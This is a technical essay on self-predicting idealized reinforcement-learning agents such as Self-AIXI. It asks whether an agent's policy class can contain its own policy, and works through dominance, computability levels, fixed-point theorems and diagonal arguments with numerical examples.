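# Can an Agent's Policy Class Contain the Agent's Own Policy?

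## What does it mean for an agent to predict its own policy?

A self-predicting agent chooses its next action partly by predicting its own later actions. The idea comes from the theory of general reinforcement learning, which studies how an agent could learn by trial and error to act well in surroundings it knows almost nothing about. The theorems in this field concern idealized agents with unlimited computing power, which nobody can build. The best known is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI learns to predict its surroundings and then searches all its possible future actions for the best plan. Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues defined in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), searches only its options for the next action and predicts what it will do after that.

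To make that prediction, Self-AIXI needs a policy class, which is a collection of candidate descriptions of its own behaviour. The theorems about the agent assume that the policy class includes the correct description. This assumption is demanding because the agent's behaviour depends on its predictions, and its predictions depend on the policy class.

### Histories, policies and environments

At each time step, the agent takes an action a from a finite set and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history h is the full record of actions and percepts so far. A policy π gives the probability π(a | h) of each action a after each history h. An environment ν gives the probability ν(e | h, a) of each percept e after each history h and action a.

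Both rules may depend on everything that has happened since the first step. Much of practical reinforcement learning assumes instead that the latest observation contains all the relevant information. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this assumption fails for any agent that learns, since its next action depends on its whole past. It would therefore be a poor assumption for an agent to make when describing itself.

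A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history. That probability is the product of the policy's probability for the first action, the environment's probability for the first percept, the policy's probability for the second action, and so on.

The agent's aim is reward, with later rewards counting for less. Following the normalization of Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, the return from time t with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 is

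(1 − γ) · (r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …),

where the factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards gives a return of 0.1, and nothing now followed by a reward of 1 at every later step gives 0.9.

The value V^π_ν(h) is the expected return when policy π acts in environment ν from history h onward. The action value Q^π_ν(h, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a now, whatever π would have chosen, and π makes every choice after that. The two are linked by the Bellman equation:

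Q^π_ν(h, a) = expected value of [(1 − γ) r + γ V^π_ν(h a e)],

with the expectation running over the percept e that ν produces, and r the reward in that percept.

### Learning by averaging

The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a countable class M of candidate environments and gives each candidate ν a positive prior weight w(ν), so that the weights sum to 1. The mixture environment ξ is the weighted average of the candidates. After each percept the agent updates by Bayes' rule:

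new weight of ν = old weight of ν × ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a).

A candidate gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the average did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) includes the proposition that a mixture of environments is itself an environment. All the definitions above, including those of values, therefore apply to ξ unchanged.

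Guarantees for this kind of learning usually assume realizability, which means that the process being predicted belongs to the predictor's class. Leike makes this assumption throughout and considers it weak when M is large enough, for instance when M contains every computable environment. If the true process is in the class, it has positive prior weight, which is what "grain of truth" means here. The phrase comes from game theory, and Leike also uses it for dominance, a related property defined below.

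Self-AIXI treats its own actions in the same way. It has a countable policy class P with prior weights ω(π), and its self-model is the mixture policy ζ:

ζ(a | h) = sum over π in P of ω(π | h) · π(a | h).

After each of its actions, Self-AIXI multiplies the weight of every candidate policy π by π(a | h) / ζ(a | h). Percepts affect the self-model only as part of the history h that the candidate policies condition on. Likewise, the agent's actions do not by themselves change the weights of environments. Self-AIXI thus has separate models of the world and of itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) studies agents with a single model of both.

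An agent has to learn its own policy from observation because it has a procedure for picking its next action, not a list of the actions that procedure will yield in every situation. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) compares this to human planning, in which people plan their future actions without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

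### An update by hand

Suppose there are two actions, left and right, and P contains two policies. After every history, π₁ goes left with probability 3/4 and π₂ goes left with probability 1/4. Each has prior weight 1/2. The agent then goes left twice.

| | Weight of π₁ | Weight of π₂ | ζ's probability that the next action is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any action | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After one left | 3/4 | 1/4 | 5/8 |
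| After two lefts | 9/10 | 1/10 | 7/10 |

At the first step, ζ gives left a probability of 1/2 · 3/4 + 1/2 · 1/4 = 1/2. The agent goes left, so the weight of π₁ becomes 1/2 × (3/4) / (1/2) = 3/4. ζ now gives left a probability of 3/4 · 3/4 + 1/4 · 1/4 = 5/8. The agent goes left again, and the weight of π₁ becomes 3/4 × (3/4) / (5/8) = 9/10.

Both candidates have a fixed probability of going left, while the probability under ζ changes from 1/2 to 5/8 to 7/10. So ζ is a policy but not one of the two in P, and an average over a class of policies usually falls outside that class.

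### One maximization in place of many

AIXI chooses the action with the highest value, assuming that all its later actions will be the best possible ones. To calculate that value, it alternates between maximizing over actions and averaging over percepts, step by step to the horizon. With two possible actions and two possible percepts at each step, there are more than a million possible histories after ten steps.

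Self-AIXI keeps the first maximum and replaces all the others with averages under its self-model:

π_S(h) = the action a that maximizes Q^ζ_ξ(h, a).

Here π_S is the agent's own policy, the one it follows. The averages still range over all those histories, so the ideal agent is no easier to run exactly. But the averages can be estimated by sampling, and Catt and colleagues remark that the value of a policy already in use is typically easier to estimate than the value of an optimal one. Their practical model was game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero, which run a search and then train a network to predict the choices that the search produced, so that the network stores some of the results of planning.

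Self-AIXI chooses an action that is, by its own estimate, at least as good as acting according to ζ, because a maximum is never below an average. The chosen action then enters the history and ζ updates on it, so the next forecast reflects the improvement.

The two-policy example gives a feel for the numbers. Let the agent know its environment, in which left always pays 1 and right always pays 0, and let γ be 0.9. If the agent goes left at the first step, it earns 1 now, and its updated self-model predicts left with probability 5/8 at every later step:

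Q(left) = 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 5/8 = 0.6625.

If it goes right, it earns nothing now, and the self-model shifts the other way:

Q(right) = 0.1 · 0 + 0.9 · 3/8 = 0.3375.

The agent goes left. In this calculation, the action both earns a reward and provides evidence about what the agent will do later. Catt and colleagues also give a formula for Q^ζ_ξ that ignores this evidence, because it averages with the weights from before the action. With that formula, the two values would be 0.55 and 0.45. Wyeth and colleagues identify this as a probable mistake, inconsistent with the rest of the paper, and use the version that updates on the latest action. Both formulas lead to the same choice in this example, but they need not in general.

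The estimate of 0.6625 is also wrong. The agent will go left at every step, since left has the higher value after every history, so its true return is 1. The estimate stays too low even with more experience. As the weight of π₁ approaches 1, the predicted probability of going left approaches 3/4, and the estimated value of going left approaches 0.775. The agent still does well because the best action in this environment does not depend on what comes later. In an environment where a first step is useful only if the agent follows it up, an agent that underestimates how likely it is to do so may not take that step.

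### From the class to the policy and back

The dependence of π_S on P runs through these stages:

1. The class P and the prior weights ω determine the mixture policy ζ.
2. The mixtures ζ and ξ determine the action values Q^ζ_ξ.
3. The action values determine the agent's own policy π_S.

Realizability for the self-model requires that π_S, the policy at the end of this list, belong to P, the class at its beginning. The true environment does not depend on the class M used to model it, so if M does not contain it, a theorist can choose a larger M without changing the environment. But enlarging P changes ζ, which may change the action values and hence π_S. Kim and Lee therefore describe the grain-of-truth condition as self-referential.

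### Membership and dominance

Three conditions are easy to confuse: π_S is in P, ζ dominates π_S, and ζ is in P.

Dominance compares the products of the probabilities that two policies assign to the actions in a history. The mixture ζ dominates π_S if there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every history, the product for ζ is at least c times the product for π_S. The mixture can therefore underestimate the probability of the agent's actual behaviour, but never by more than a factor of 1/c, however long the history.

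If π_S is in P, then ζ dominates it. The product for ζ is the sum, over all policies in P, of each policy's prior weight times its product. One term of that sum is ω(π_S) times the product for π_S, and the other terms cannot be negative, so c = ω(π_S) works. None of the other implications holds in general, as the following small classes show. Each example uses equal prior weights, a known environment where left gives reward 1 and right gives reward 0, and a π_S that always goes left.

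| Policies in P | Is π_S in P? | Does ζ dominate π_S? | Is ζ in P? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left with probability 3/4; left with probability 1/4 | No | No | No |
| Always left; fair coin at every step | Yes | Yes, with c = 1/2 | No |
| Fair coin at the first step and left ever after; fair coin at every step | No | Yes, with c = 1/4 | No |
| Fair coin at every step | No | No | Yes |

Catt and colleagues blur the distinction in their paragraph on limitations, where they state the requirement that π_S be in P and describe it in parentheses as the mixture policy being part of the class. Neither condition implies the other, since the class made up of "always left" and the fair coin contains π_S but not ζ, and the class with only the fair coin contains ζ but not π_S. Moreover, ζ can be added to P as a further candidate by scaling down the other weights to make room. The new mixture is an average of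 ζ with itself, so the predictions and π_S stay the same, and π_S is no closer to being in the class. Wyeth and colleagues first construct a class that contains a dominant mixture, and then give a separate argument that π_S belongs to the class too.

The convergence proofs need dominance, or something slightly weaker. Catt and colleagues state their lemma for policies in P, but the proof uses membership only to get dominance. Dominance implies that any event with probability zero under ζ also has probability zero under π_S, a property called absolute continuity. By a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962, absolute continuity implies merging, which means that the forecasts of the whole future under ζ converge to the true probabilities along the histories that the agent actually produces. Wyeth and colleagues accordingly define Self-AIXI for any dominant ζ, whether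 or not it is a weighted average.

An example from Leike shows that absolute continuity can hold without dominance. A source emits 1 with probability 2/3 until its first 0, and from then on behaves like a fair coin. The predictor always assigns probability 1/2 to each bit. It gives a run of t ones (3/4)^t times the true probability, so no positive constant c satisfies the dominance condition. But with probability 1 the run of ones eventually ends, and after that the predictor's probabilities are exactly right.

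So π_S does not have to be in P, as long as ζ stays close enough to π_S in this sense. Membership is still the usual way to ensure this, because it guarantees dominance whatever else P contains.

### Levels of computability

Whether π_S can belong to P depends heavily on how hard each is to compute. Wyeth and colleagues distinguish four levels of difficulty, and a number that depends on some input can illustrate each one.

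- A function is computable if a program gives its exact value. A policy that goes left with probability 3/4 after every history is an example, since the program simply prints the fraction.
- A function is estimable if a program can approximate it to any precision fixed in advance. A probability of 1/√2 has no finite decimal expansion, but one can compute it to within a millionth or a billionth on request.
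- A function is lower semicomputable if a program can approach it from below, without necessarily ever revealing how far there is to go. Take the function that is 1 if a given program eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. One starts with the guess 0, runs the program, and changes the guess to 1 if it halts. As long as it is still running, the guess of 0 remains provisional.
- A function is limit-computable if a program's guesses converge to it, possibly moving both up and down, with no indication of when they are close. Take two programs, and the function that is 1 if the first halts and the second never does, and 0 otherwise. The guess may go from 0 to 1 when the first program halts and back to 0 when the second one does.

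Each level includes the ones before it. Many authors say "computable" where Wyeth and colleagues say "estimable". For true probability distributions over finitely many actions, estimable and lower semicomputable are equivalent. The probabilities sum to 1, so lower bounds on the probabilities of all the other actions give an upper bound on the probability of the remaining one.

Both averaging and maximizing can move an object to a higher level of the computability hierarchy. Solomonoff's prior, the standard universal mixture for predicting sequences, is lower semicomputable. Predicting the next symbol with it requires dividing one lower semicomputable quantity by another, and Leike shows that the result is limit-computable but no longer lower semicomputable. Catt and colleagues note that ζ is a predictor of this kind if P consists of all computable policies.

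Ties make maximizing difficult. If two actions have exactly the same value, either choice is fine, but no approximation, however precise, can establish that the values are equal and not just very close. This is largely why AIXI is not even limit-computable, at least for some choices of the universal machine that defines its prior. Leike shows that versions of AIXI that accept slightly less than the best value are limit-computable. Self-AIXI also takes a maximum as its last step, so π_S may not be estimable even if every policy in P is, along with ζ and the action values.

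## Why not simply add the agent's policy to the class?

If the agent's own policy is missing from P, the obvious fix is to add it. Catt and colleagues come close to proposing this. They note that the mixture environment ξ may lie outside the class M, and that it can be added to M with some weight if the other weights are scaled down. They then say that π_S must similarly be in P, and leave the choice of policy class to future work.

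The two additions have different effects. Adding ξ to M changes no prediction, for the same reason that adding ζ to P changes none: the new mixture is an average of the old one with itself. Now suppose π_S enters P with weight ε, and write ζ₀ for the mixture before the addition. For any sequence of actions, the new mixture gives the probability

ε · π_S + (1 − ε) · ζ₀,

which differs from ζ₀ unless π_S and ζ₀ already agree. If this changes the agent's best action after some history, the policy just added is no longer the policy the agent follows.

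### A case where the formula matters

Whether this happens to a single agent depends on which action-value formula it uses. In one example, the agent knows the environment and can get a reward only at the second step. If it goes right at the first step, the reward is 0.6 whatever it does next. If it goes left at the first step, the reward is 1 for going left again and 0 for going right. P contains only the fair coin, and the agent goes left whenever two actions tie.

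After a first left, the coin goes left again half the time, so the expected reward is 0.5 for going left and 0.6 for going right. Both rewards arrive at the second step, so the discount factor does not affect the comparison. The agent therefore goes right at the first step. After any other history it goes left, including the history in which it has just gone left. We now add this policy, π_S, to P and give each candidate weight 1/2.

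Under Catt and colleagues' formula, which uses the weights from before the action, the predicted chance of a second left is now 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1 = 0.75. Going left is now the better choice, so the agent's policy becomes "always left", which is not in P. In this example, adding that policy as well is enough for P to contain the agent's policy, because both added policies go left again after a first left, and the agent keeps going left.

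The outcome is different with the formula that updates on the latest action. The added policy never goes left at the first step, so going left there reduces its weight to zero and leaves only the coin. The value of going left is still 0.5, so the agent still goes right, and its policy is now in the class.

This second outcome is general. Suppose that ζ₀ gives every finite action sequence positive probability, that π_S is deterministic, and that the agent breaks ties by a fixed order of preference among actions. After a history h, consider the possible actions in turn:

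- An action that π_S would not take rules out the added policy. Its value is the same as before the addition.
- For the action that π_S does take, the new value is a weighted average of its old value and the value of taking it and then following π_S. The latter is at least as high. Choosing the best action once and then following ζ₀ is worth at least as much as following ζ₀ throughout, choosing the best action twice is worth at least as much as choosing it once, and so on, with discounting making the remainder negligible.

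The action that π_S takes had the highest value before the policy was added and still has it. If h already contains an action that π_S would not have taken, the added policy has no weight and nothing changes. So for a single Self-AIXI agent with updated action values, one can simply add the agent's policy to the class. The agent then learns to predict its own behaviour but behaves as before. In the example, it keeps collecting 0.6 when it could collect 1, because it never finds out that it would have followed up.

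### Two agents that model each other

With a second agent, the shortcut is no longer available. Meulemans and colleagues describe two players who know the rules of their game but not each other's policies. Each player has a class of candidate policies for the other and plays the best response to the resulting mixture. The repair then goes as follows:

1. Player 1's policy π¹ is missing from the class that player 2 uses, so one adds it.
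2. Player 2's predictions change, and its best response may change from π² to some new policy.
3. The new policy may be missing from the class that player 1 uses, even if that class contained π². One adds the new policy there.
4. Player 1's predictions change, and its best response may no longer be π¹.

Here, an added policy describes another player. A player that learns more about its opponent may change its policy, and often that is the point of learning. Repeating the process for infinitely many rounds and pooling all the added policies doesn't solve the problem. The pooled class is still countable, but it needs its own prior, and the best response to that new mixture may be a policy that no earlier round produced. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that the classes have to be a "fixed point", already rich enough to contain the optimal agents defined over them.

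The circularity arises even without a model of actions. Kim and Lee study an agent called AIQI, which predicts the return from each available action and, apart from occasional random exploration, takes the action with the highest predicted return. Its class has to contain the true distribution of those returns. The returns depend on the agent's later actions, which depend on its predictor, which depends on the class.

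### Classes that are too small or too large

A class that contains its own agent's policy is easy to find. Let P contain only AIXI's policy, the optimal one for ξ. The self-model ζ is then that policy, so the agent assumes all its later actions will be optimal, and its highest-value action is the one AIXI would take. If the agent breaks ties as AIXI does, its policy π_S is AIXI's policy, which P contains.

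With discounted rewards, a class P that contains a single policy π is self-consistent only if π is optimal. If the agent's choices agree with π after every history, then no change to a single action of π can improve it, and a policy that no such change can improve is optimal. To build a self-consistent class of one policy, a designer must therefore solve the entire planning problem first, doing the work that self-prediction was meant to replace. The agent also has nothing to learn about itself. For the same reason, Wyeth and colleagues dismiss the analogous solution for games, which is to take any Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', and let each player's class contain only that player's equilibrium strategy.

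The class of all policies contains π_S, but it is uncountable, so a prior cannot give every member positive weight. Wyeth and colleagues point out that no mixture can dominate the whole class either. Some policies ignore percepts and follow one fixed infinite sequence of actions. If ζ dominates such a policy with constant c, then ζ gives that policy's entire sequence a probability of at least c. At most ten sequences can each have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can each have 1/100 or more, and so on. So ζ can dominate only countably many of these policies, but there are uncountably many.

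A useful class has to lie between these extremes. It should be countable and varied enough for learning, and should contain the policy that results from it.

### Extending a class by one policy

By a standard fixed-point theorem, such classes exist under weak conditions. Let P be countable, and let its mixture ζ₀ give every finite action sequence positive probability, whatever the percepts. Choose a weight ε between 0 and 1. Then there is a policy π*, possibly stochastic, such that if we add π* to P with weight ε and multiply the other weights by 1 − ε, π* always chooses among the actions with the highest value under the new mixture. So π* is a possible π_S for the enlarged class and belongs to that class.

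The condition on P is mild, since including the fair coin is enough to meet it. Meulemans and colleagues impose a similar requirement, which they call a "grain of uncertainty", on their joint model of agent and environment.

Shizuo Kakutani proved the theorem for finite-dimensional spaces in 1941. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, extended it to infinite-dimensional spaces, as did Ky Fan, and the general version is named after all three. If a map F assigns to each point x of a compact convex set a non-empty convex subset F(x) of that set, and F has a closed graph, then F has a fixed point, meaning a point x that lies in F(x). The graph is closed if y is in F(x) whenever xₙ converges to x and points yₙ in F(xₙ) converge to y. Glicksberg covers the set with finitely many small neighbourhoods, uses Kakutani's theorem to find an approximate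 fixed point for each covering, and obtains an exact one as the neighbourhoods shrink.

To apply the theorem, we guess a policy π, work out how the agent would act if π were added to the class, and look for a guess that matches the agent's resulting policy.

A policy assigns a probability distribution over actions to each history. There are countably many histories and finitely many actions. Averaging two policies history by history gives another policy, so the space of policies is convex. We say that policies converge when their probabilities converge at each history separately. Under this definition the space is also compact, because it is a product of compact sets.

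**The self-model.** Write Z₀(h) and Π(h) for the products of the probabilities that ζ₀ and π give to the actions in h, and Z₀(ha) and Π(ha) for the same products with one more action a. If π is the added policy, the new mixture predicts a after h with probability

ζ_π(a | h) = [(1 − ε) Z₀(ha) + ε Π(ha)] / [(1 − ε) Z₀(h) + ε Π(h)].

The denominator is at least (1 − ε) Z₀(h), which is positive by assumption. So a small change in π makes only a small change in the prediction. Without the assumption, the denominator could approach zero and the prediction could jump.

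**The action values** must also depend continuously on π. Because of discounting, the rewards after the first m steps contribute at most γ^m to the return. Up to that error, which shrinks to zero as m grows, an action value depends on the predictions at finitely many histories. Each of those predictions is continuous in π, so the action value is too.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. An agent can collect a reward at any time, and the reward after waiting t steps is (t + 1)/(t + 2). Without discounting, each extra step of waiting increases the reward. The policies "wait t steps, then collect" converge to "wait forever", but their values approach 1 while the value of waiting forever is 0. With a discount factor γ below 1, the value of waiting t steps is proportional to γ^t (t + 1)/(t + 2), which has a maximum at some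 finite t. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists whenever the discount weights have a finite sum, as geometric ones do. The one-policy class above also relies on this result.

Let F map each policy π to the set of all policies that, after every history, use only actions with the highest value under ζ_π. There is always at least one such action, so F(π) is not empty. Any weighted average of two policies in F(π) also uses only these actions, so F(π) is convex. To show that F has a closed graph, suppose that πₙ converges to π and that policies π′ₙ in F(πₙ) converge to π′. If π′ uses an action after a history h, then π′ₙ also uses it after h for all large n, so the action has the highest value under ζ_πₙ for all large n. Since the values are continuous, the action also has the highest value under ζ_π, and therefore π′ is in F(π).

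The theorem now yields a policy π* that lies in F(π*), as the extension requires. The same proof works for both versions of the action value. *Reflective Oracles (2015)* uses the infinite-dimensional theorem to prove a related result, that a machine can consistently make queries about its own output.

### Why ties need randomization

The convexity of F(π) depends on letting the agent randomize between equally good actions. In the earlier environment where going right pays 0.6, with updated action values, let P contain the fair coin and one added policy, each with weight 1/2. The added policy goes left at the first step with probability p and always goes left afterwards.

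| p | Weight of the added policy after a first left | Predicted chance of a second left | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Right |
| 1/8 | 1/5 | 0.6 | Tie |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.75 | Left |
| 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 | Left |

The agent's best choice switches from right to left as p passes 1/8, and at exactly 1/8 both actions are optimal. If the agent had to be deterministic, F would contain "right" and "left" at that point but nothing in between, and the theorem would not apply. If the agent can randomize, F contains every probability from 0 to 1 at that point, which removes this obstacle to applying the theorem.

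Three values of p (0, 1/8 and 1) agree with the agent's own choices. So more than one policy can complete a class, and the theorem gives no way to choose among them. The choice matters, since an agent with p = 0 gets 0.6 and an agent with p = 1 gets 1.

This example also has deterministic solutions, and the argument about adding π_S shows that a single agent with updated values always has one. Some games have none. If one player wins when both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins when they differ, then for any deterministic pair of choices, the loser would do better by switching. Kim and Lee likewise describe random tie-breaking as essential to their solution, which relies on reflective oracles.

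### What the extension leaves open

The theorem shows that π* exists but gives no method for computing it. The proof relies on exact action values and exact ties, which no approximation can confirm. Adding a deterministic π_S directly is more explicit, but π_S may still be harder to compute than any policy already in P. Neither approach gives the designer a list of programs that covers the enlarged class.

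The added policy is also specific to one agent, because it depends on the prior, the weight ε, the environment model ξ and the discount factor. If any of these changes, the agent may follow a policy that the class lacks. Wyeth and colleagues aim for a single class that contains the optimal policies for every reasonable prior over that class.

The class may also lack simple variants of π*, such as the policy that swaps left and right wherever π* uses them, or the policy that copies π* for a hundred steps and then always goes left. A prior is rather arbitrary if it gives weight to a policy but none to the same policy with the actions renamed. One could add a fixed list of variants together with π* and apply the theorem to all of them at once, provided each variant depends continuously on π*. The resulting class would still not be closed under every computable modification of its policies, unlike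 the class that Wyeth and colleagues construct.

A class that several agents share is even harder to construct. For two given players in one repeated game, with fixed priors and moves that both can see, the fixed-point argument works with pairs of policies rather than single policies, but each pair is specific to its game. Wyeth and colleagues require P to contain a policy for each player that is optimal given that player's beliefs, whichever game from a given class is played and whichever policies from P the other players follow. Adding one policy per player cannot ensure that.

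## What does diagonalization rule out?

The fixed-point theorem supplies a suitable class for one agent in one environment. No single computable self-model works in every computable environment, though a designer would prefer one that did. The proof is a diagonal argument, which uses a candidate to construct a case where that candidate fails. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the version for prediction in 1963.

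### Putnam's argument

Putnam was criticizing Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to define by formula how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. As Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reconstructs it, the argument sets two conditions for an ideal predictor:

1. If the data follow a computable pattern, the predictor eventually gives each next item of the pattern a probability above 1/2, and keeps doing so.
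2. The predictor is computable.

No computable predictor can learn to predict every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor of zeros and ones, we can build a sequence that it fails to predict. At each step, we compute the probability it assigns to the next symbol being 1. If that probability is above 1/2, we write 0, and otherwise we write 1. We then repeat the procedure with the longer sequence. The resulting sequence is computable because the procedure uses only the predictor, yet the predictor never assigns the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2.

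The predictor assigns the first t symbols of this sequence a probability of at most 2^−t, so it gives the infinite sequence probability zero. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) states the general result that every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* points out that a different computable predictor could forecast that sequence perfectly, because the program that generates a sequence can also predict it. However, no single computable predictor learns every computable sequence.

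Putnam's own second condition was weaker, requiring only that we can compute how many more confirming observations would push the predictor's probability above 1/2. This is enough for a contradiction. We write ones until the predictor gives a probability above 1/2 to the next bit being 1, then write a 0 and start again. The predictor therefore gives the wrong bit a probability above 1/2 infinitely often.

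Putnam thought that scientists avoid the problem by accepting the first proposed hypothesis that still fits the data. This method learns any computable pattern if somebody proposes it. Sterkenburg replies that a Bayesian mixture similarly learns any pattern in its class, and that a computable method of either kind misses some pattern. For a self-predicting agent, P is the list of proposals, and the agent needs that list to include its own policy.

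### A prize for the less expected action

No natural process need follow Putnam's sequence. With self-prediction, however, a suitable reward is enough to make the agent produce such a sequence itself.

Suppose an agent has two actions, left and right, and a computable self-model ζ whose probabilities are exact fractions. The environment runs the program for ζ on the history so far. The agent gets reward 1 if it takes the action to which ζ gives the lower probability, and 0 otherwise. If the probabilities are equal, left gets the reward. The agent knows all this, and its discount factor γ is below 1/2.

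After any history, the two action values satisfy these bounds:

- The action that pays brings a reward of 1 now, so its value is at least 1 − γ.
- The other action brings nothing now, and later rewards can contribute at most γ.

Since γ is below 1/2, 1 − γ is larger than γ, so the agent always takes the rewarded action, to which ζ gave a probability of at most 1/2. This holds for both versions of the action-value formula, because the bounds require only that later rewards lie between 0 and 1.

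Log loss can be used to test whether P contains π_S. The loss at each step is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that ζ gave to the action taken. That probability is at most 1/2 here, so the loss is at least one bit. Suppose that P contains π_S with prior weight 2^−10. Since π_S is deterministic, ζ would give the agent's whole sequence of actions a probability of at least 2^−10, however long the sequence, and the total loss could never exceed 10 bits. But after step 11 the total loss is at least 11 bits, so P does not contain π_S with that weight. With a weight of 2^−1000, the same contradiction would arise at step 1001.

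Dominance and absolute continuity also fail, because ζ gives the agent's infinite sequence of actions probability zero. The predictions also don't improve with experience.

One example is the mixture updated by hand earlier, in which π₁ goes left with probability 3/4, π₂ goes left with probability 1/4, and each has prior weight 1/2.

| Step | ζ's probability of left | Action that pays | Total log loss in bits |
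|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Left | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5/8 | Right | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | Left | 3.4 |
| 4 | 5/8 | Right | 4.8 |

Each right action cancels the evidence from the left action before it, so the agent alternates between the two forever. The total loss passes 10 bits at step 9. Neither candidate describes the agent's behaviour, even though it is very simple.

We could add the alternating policy to P. If the environment still gives rewards according to the old ζ, the agent still alternates, and the new self-model learns to predict it. But we can build another adverse environment from the new self-model. With equal weights on the three candidates, the new self-model predicts left with probability 2/3 at the first step, so this environment rewards right, and the agent's first action already rules out the alternating policy. This is compatible with the earlier result that one can add a single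 agent's policy to its class, because that result holds the environment fixed, while the diagonal argument chooses the environment after fixing the self-model.

Two of the assumptions are only for convenience. If the agent is more patient, the environment can halve the prize at every step, so that all later prizes together are worth less than the current one for any γ below 1. If ζ is only estimable, the environment may be unable to tell which action ζ rated less likely when the probabilities are nearly equal. It can instead estimate ζ's probability of left to within 1/100, and pay for left if the estimate is at most 1/2 and for right otherwise. The agent then always takes an action to which ζ gave probability at most 0.51. The loss is at least 0.97 bits a step, so the total still exceeds the 10-bit limit by step 11.

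### Self-models that no program can compute

Idealized agents have unlimited computing power, so one might accept an uncomputable ζ. If P contains every computable policy, its mixture ζ dominates all of them. The environment that rewards the action with lower probability under ζ is then no longer computable, because it would have to compute ζ.

How much this helps depends on what the agent has to predict. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) distinguishes two senses in which a predictor could be universal. In the first, it succeeds on data from every computable source, as the mixture over all computable sources does. In the second, it is one of the possible prediction methods and does about as well as any other. If the possible methods are the computable ones, the mixture does about as well as each of them but is not universal in the second sense, because it is not itself computable.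 Someone who only wants to predict an external world might be content with the first sense, but a self-predicting agent has to predict behaviour that depends on its own predictor. If ζ is harder to compute than the policies in P, π_S may be too.

This causes no problem in an easy environment. If going left always gives a reward of 1 and going right always gives 0, the agent may always go left whatever the details of ζ, and P contains that policy. But nothing guarantees that π_S is computable in general.

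The standard way to avoid diagonalization in computability theory is to admit programs that may run forever. For example, in a numbered list of all programs, one program might take a number x, run program number x on input x, and add 1 to the result. If every program halted, this one would differ from every program on the list, so it could not be on the list itself. It can be on the list if programs are allowed to run forever, because it then never halts when given its own number.

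Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin developed the corresponding idea for probabilities. Their class includes programs that may stop producing symbols, so the probabilities of the possible continuations can add up to less than 1. These generalized distributions are lower semicomputable, and some mixtures of the whole class belong to the class.

This applies only to the probabilities of whole sequences. Predictors and policies need conditional probabilities, which are ratios of sequence probabilities, and for a universal mixture these ratios are not lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg proves this with a variant of Putnam's original argument. If a program could approximate the predicted probability of a 1 from below, we could write ones until the lower bound passed 1/2, then write a 0 and start again. The bound must eventually pass 1/2 because a sequence that continues with ones forever is computable,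 and the predictor learns every computable sequence. The result would be a computable sequence that the predictor fails to learn, which is a contradiction.

Because the ratio is limit-computable, the class could be enlarged to contain all limit-computable predictors, but Putnam's first construction would still apply. It works on these predictors if it is given a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any given program halts, and the sequence it produces is again limit-computable. Sterkenburg notes that the same happens at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, in which each level adds an oracle for the halting problem of the level below.

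### Optimal agents outside their own class

Maximizing adds difficulty, which is why AIXI can fail to be even limit-computable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that finding an optimal policy is Π⁰₂-hard, meaning at least as hard as deciding whether a given program halts on every input, which even a halting oracle cannot decide. Finding a policy within ε of the optimal value is possible in the limit, but still undecidable. An agent that accepts slightly less than the best value is therefore closer to its class but still outside it.

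A repeated game of Matching Pennies shows why a lower semicomputable class cannot contain its own Bayes-optimal agent, which maximizes expected return under the class's mixture. In each round, the agent gets 1 if its choice matches the opponent's and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent's class includes every lower semicomputable opponent, and the agent is deterministic and computable.

1. One computable opponent runs the agent's program to find its next choice and plays the opposite. The agent's return is 0.
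2. This opponent is in the class, so the agent's forecasts of the opponent's next choice approach certainty.
3. Matching that choice just once would be worth nearly 1 − γ by the agent's own estimate.
4. The agent's estimate of its return under its present policy approaches the true value, which is 0.

Eventually, the agent could do better by its own estimate, so it was not optimal. A deterministic Bayes-optimal agent for this class is therefore not computable. It is not lower semicomputable either, because any lower semicomputable deterministic policy that always chooses an action is also computable.

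If two players try to predict each other by running each other's programs, neither finishes. Giving both a halting oracle doesn't solve the problem because, as *Reflective Oracles* explains, a machine with a halting oracle can predict an ordinary program but cannot in general predict another machine with the same oracle.

### Lawvere's theorem

These arguments have a common form, which William Lawvere stated in 1969. *On fixed-point theorems in synthetic computability* (Bauer, 2019) gives his theorem as follows: if there is a surjection from A to B^A, the set of functions from A to B, then every function from B to B has a fixed point. A surjection is a map that reaches every element of its target.

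Let A be a set of agents and B the set of things an agent can do. The map e gives each agent x a policy, and e(x)(y) is what x does when it meets agent y. Suppose that every function from A to B is the policy of some agent. Given any f, consider the policy

g(y) = f(e(y)(y)),

which looks up what y does when it meets itself and applies f to the answer. By assumption, some agent a has this policy. When a meets itself, it does e(a)(a), and by the definition of g this equals f(e(a)(a)). So e(a)(a) is a fixed point of f.

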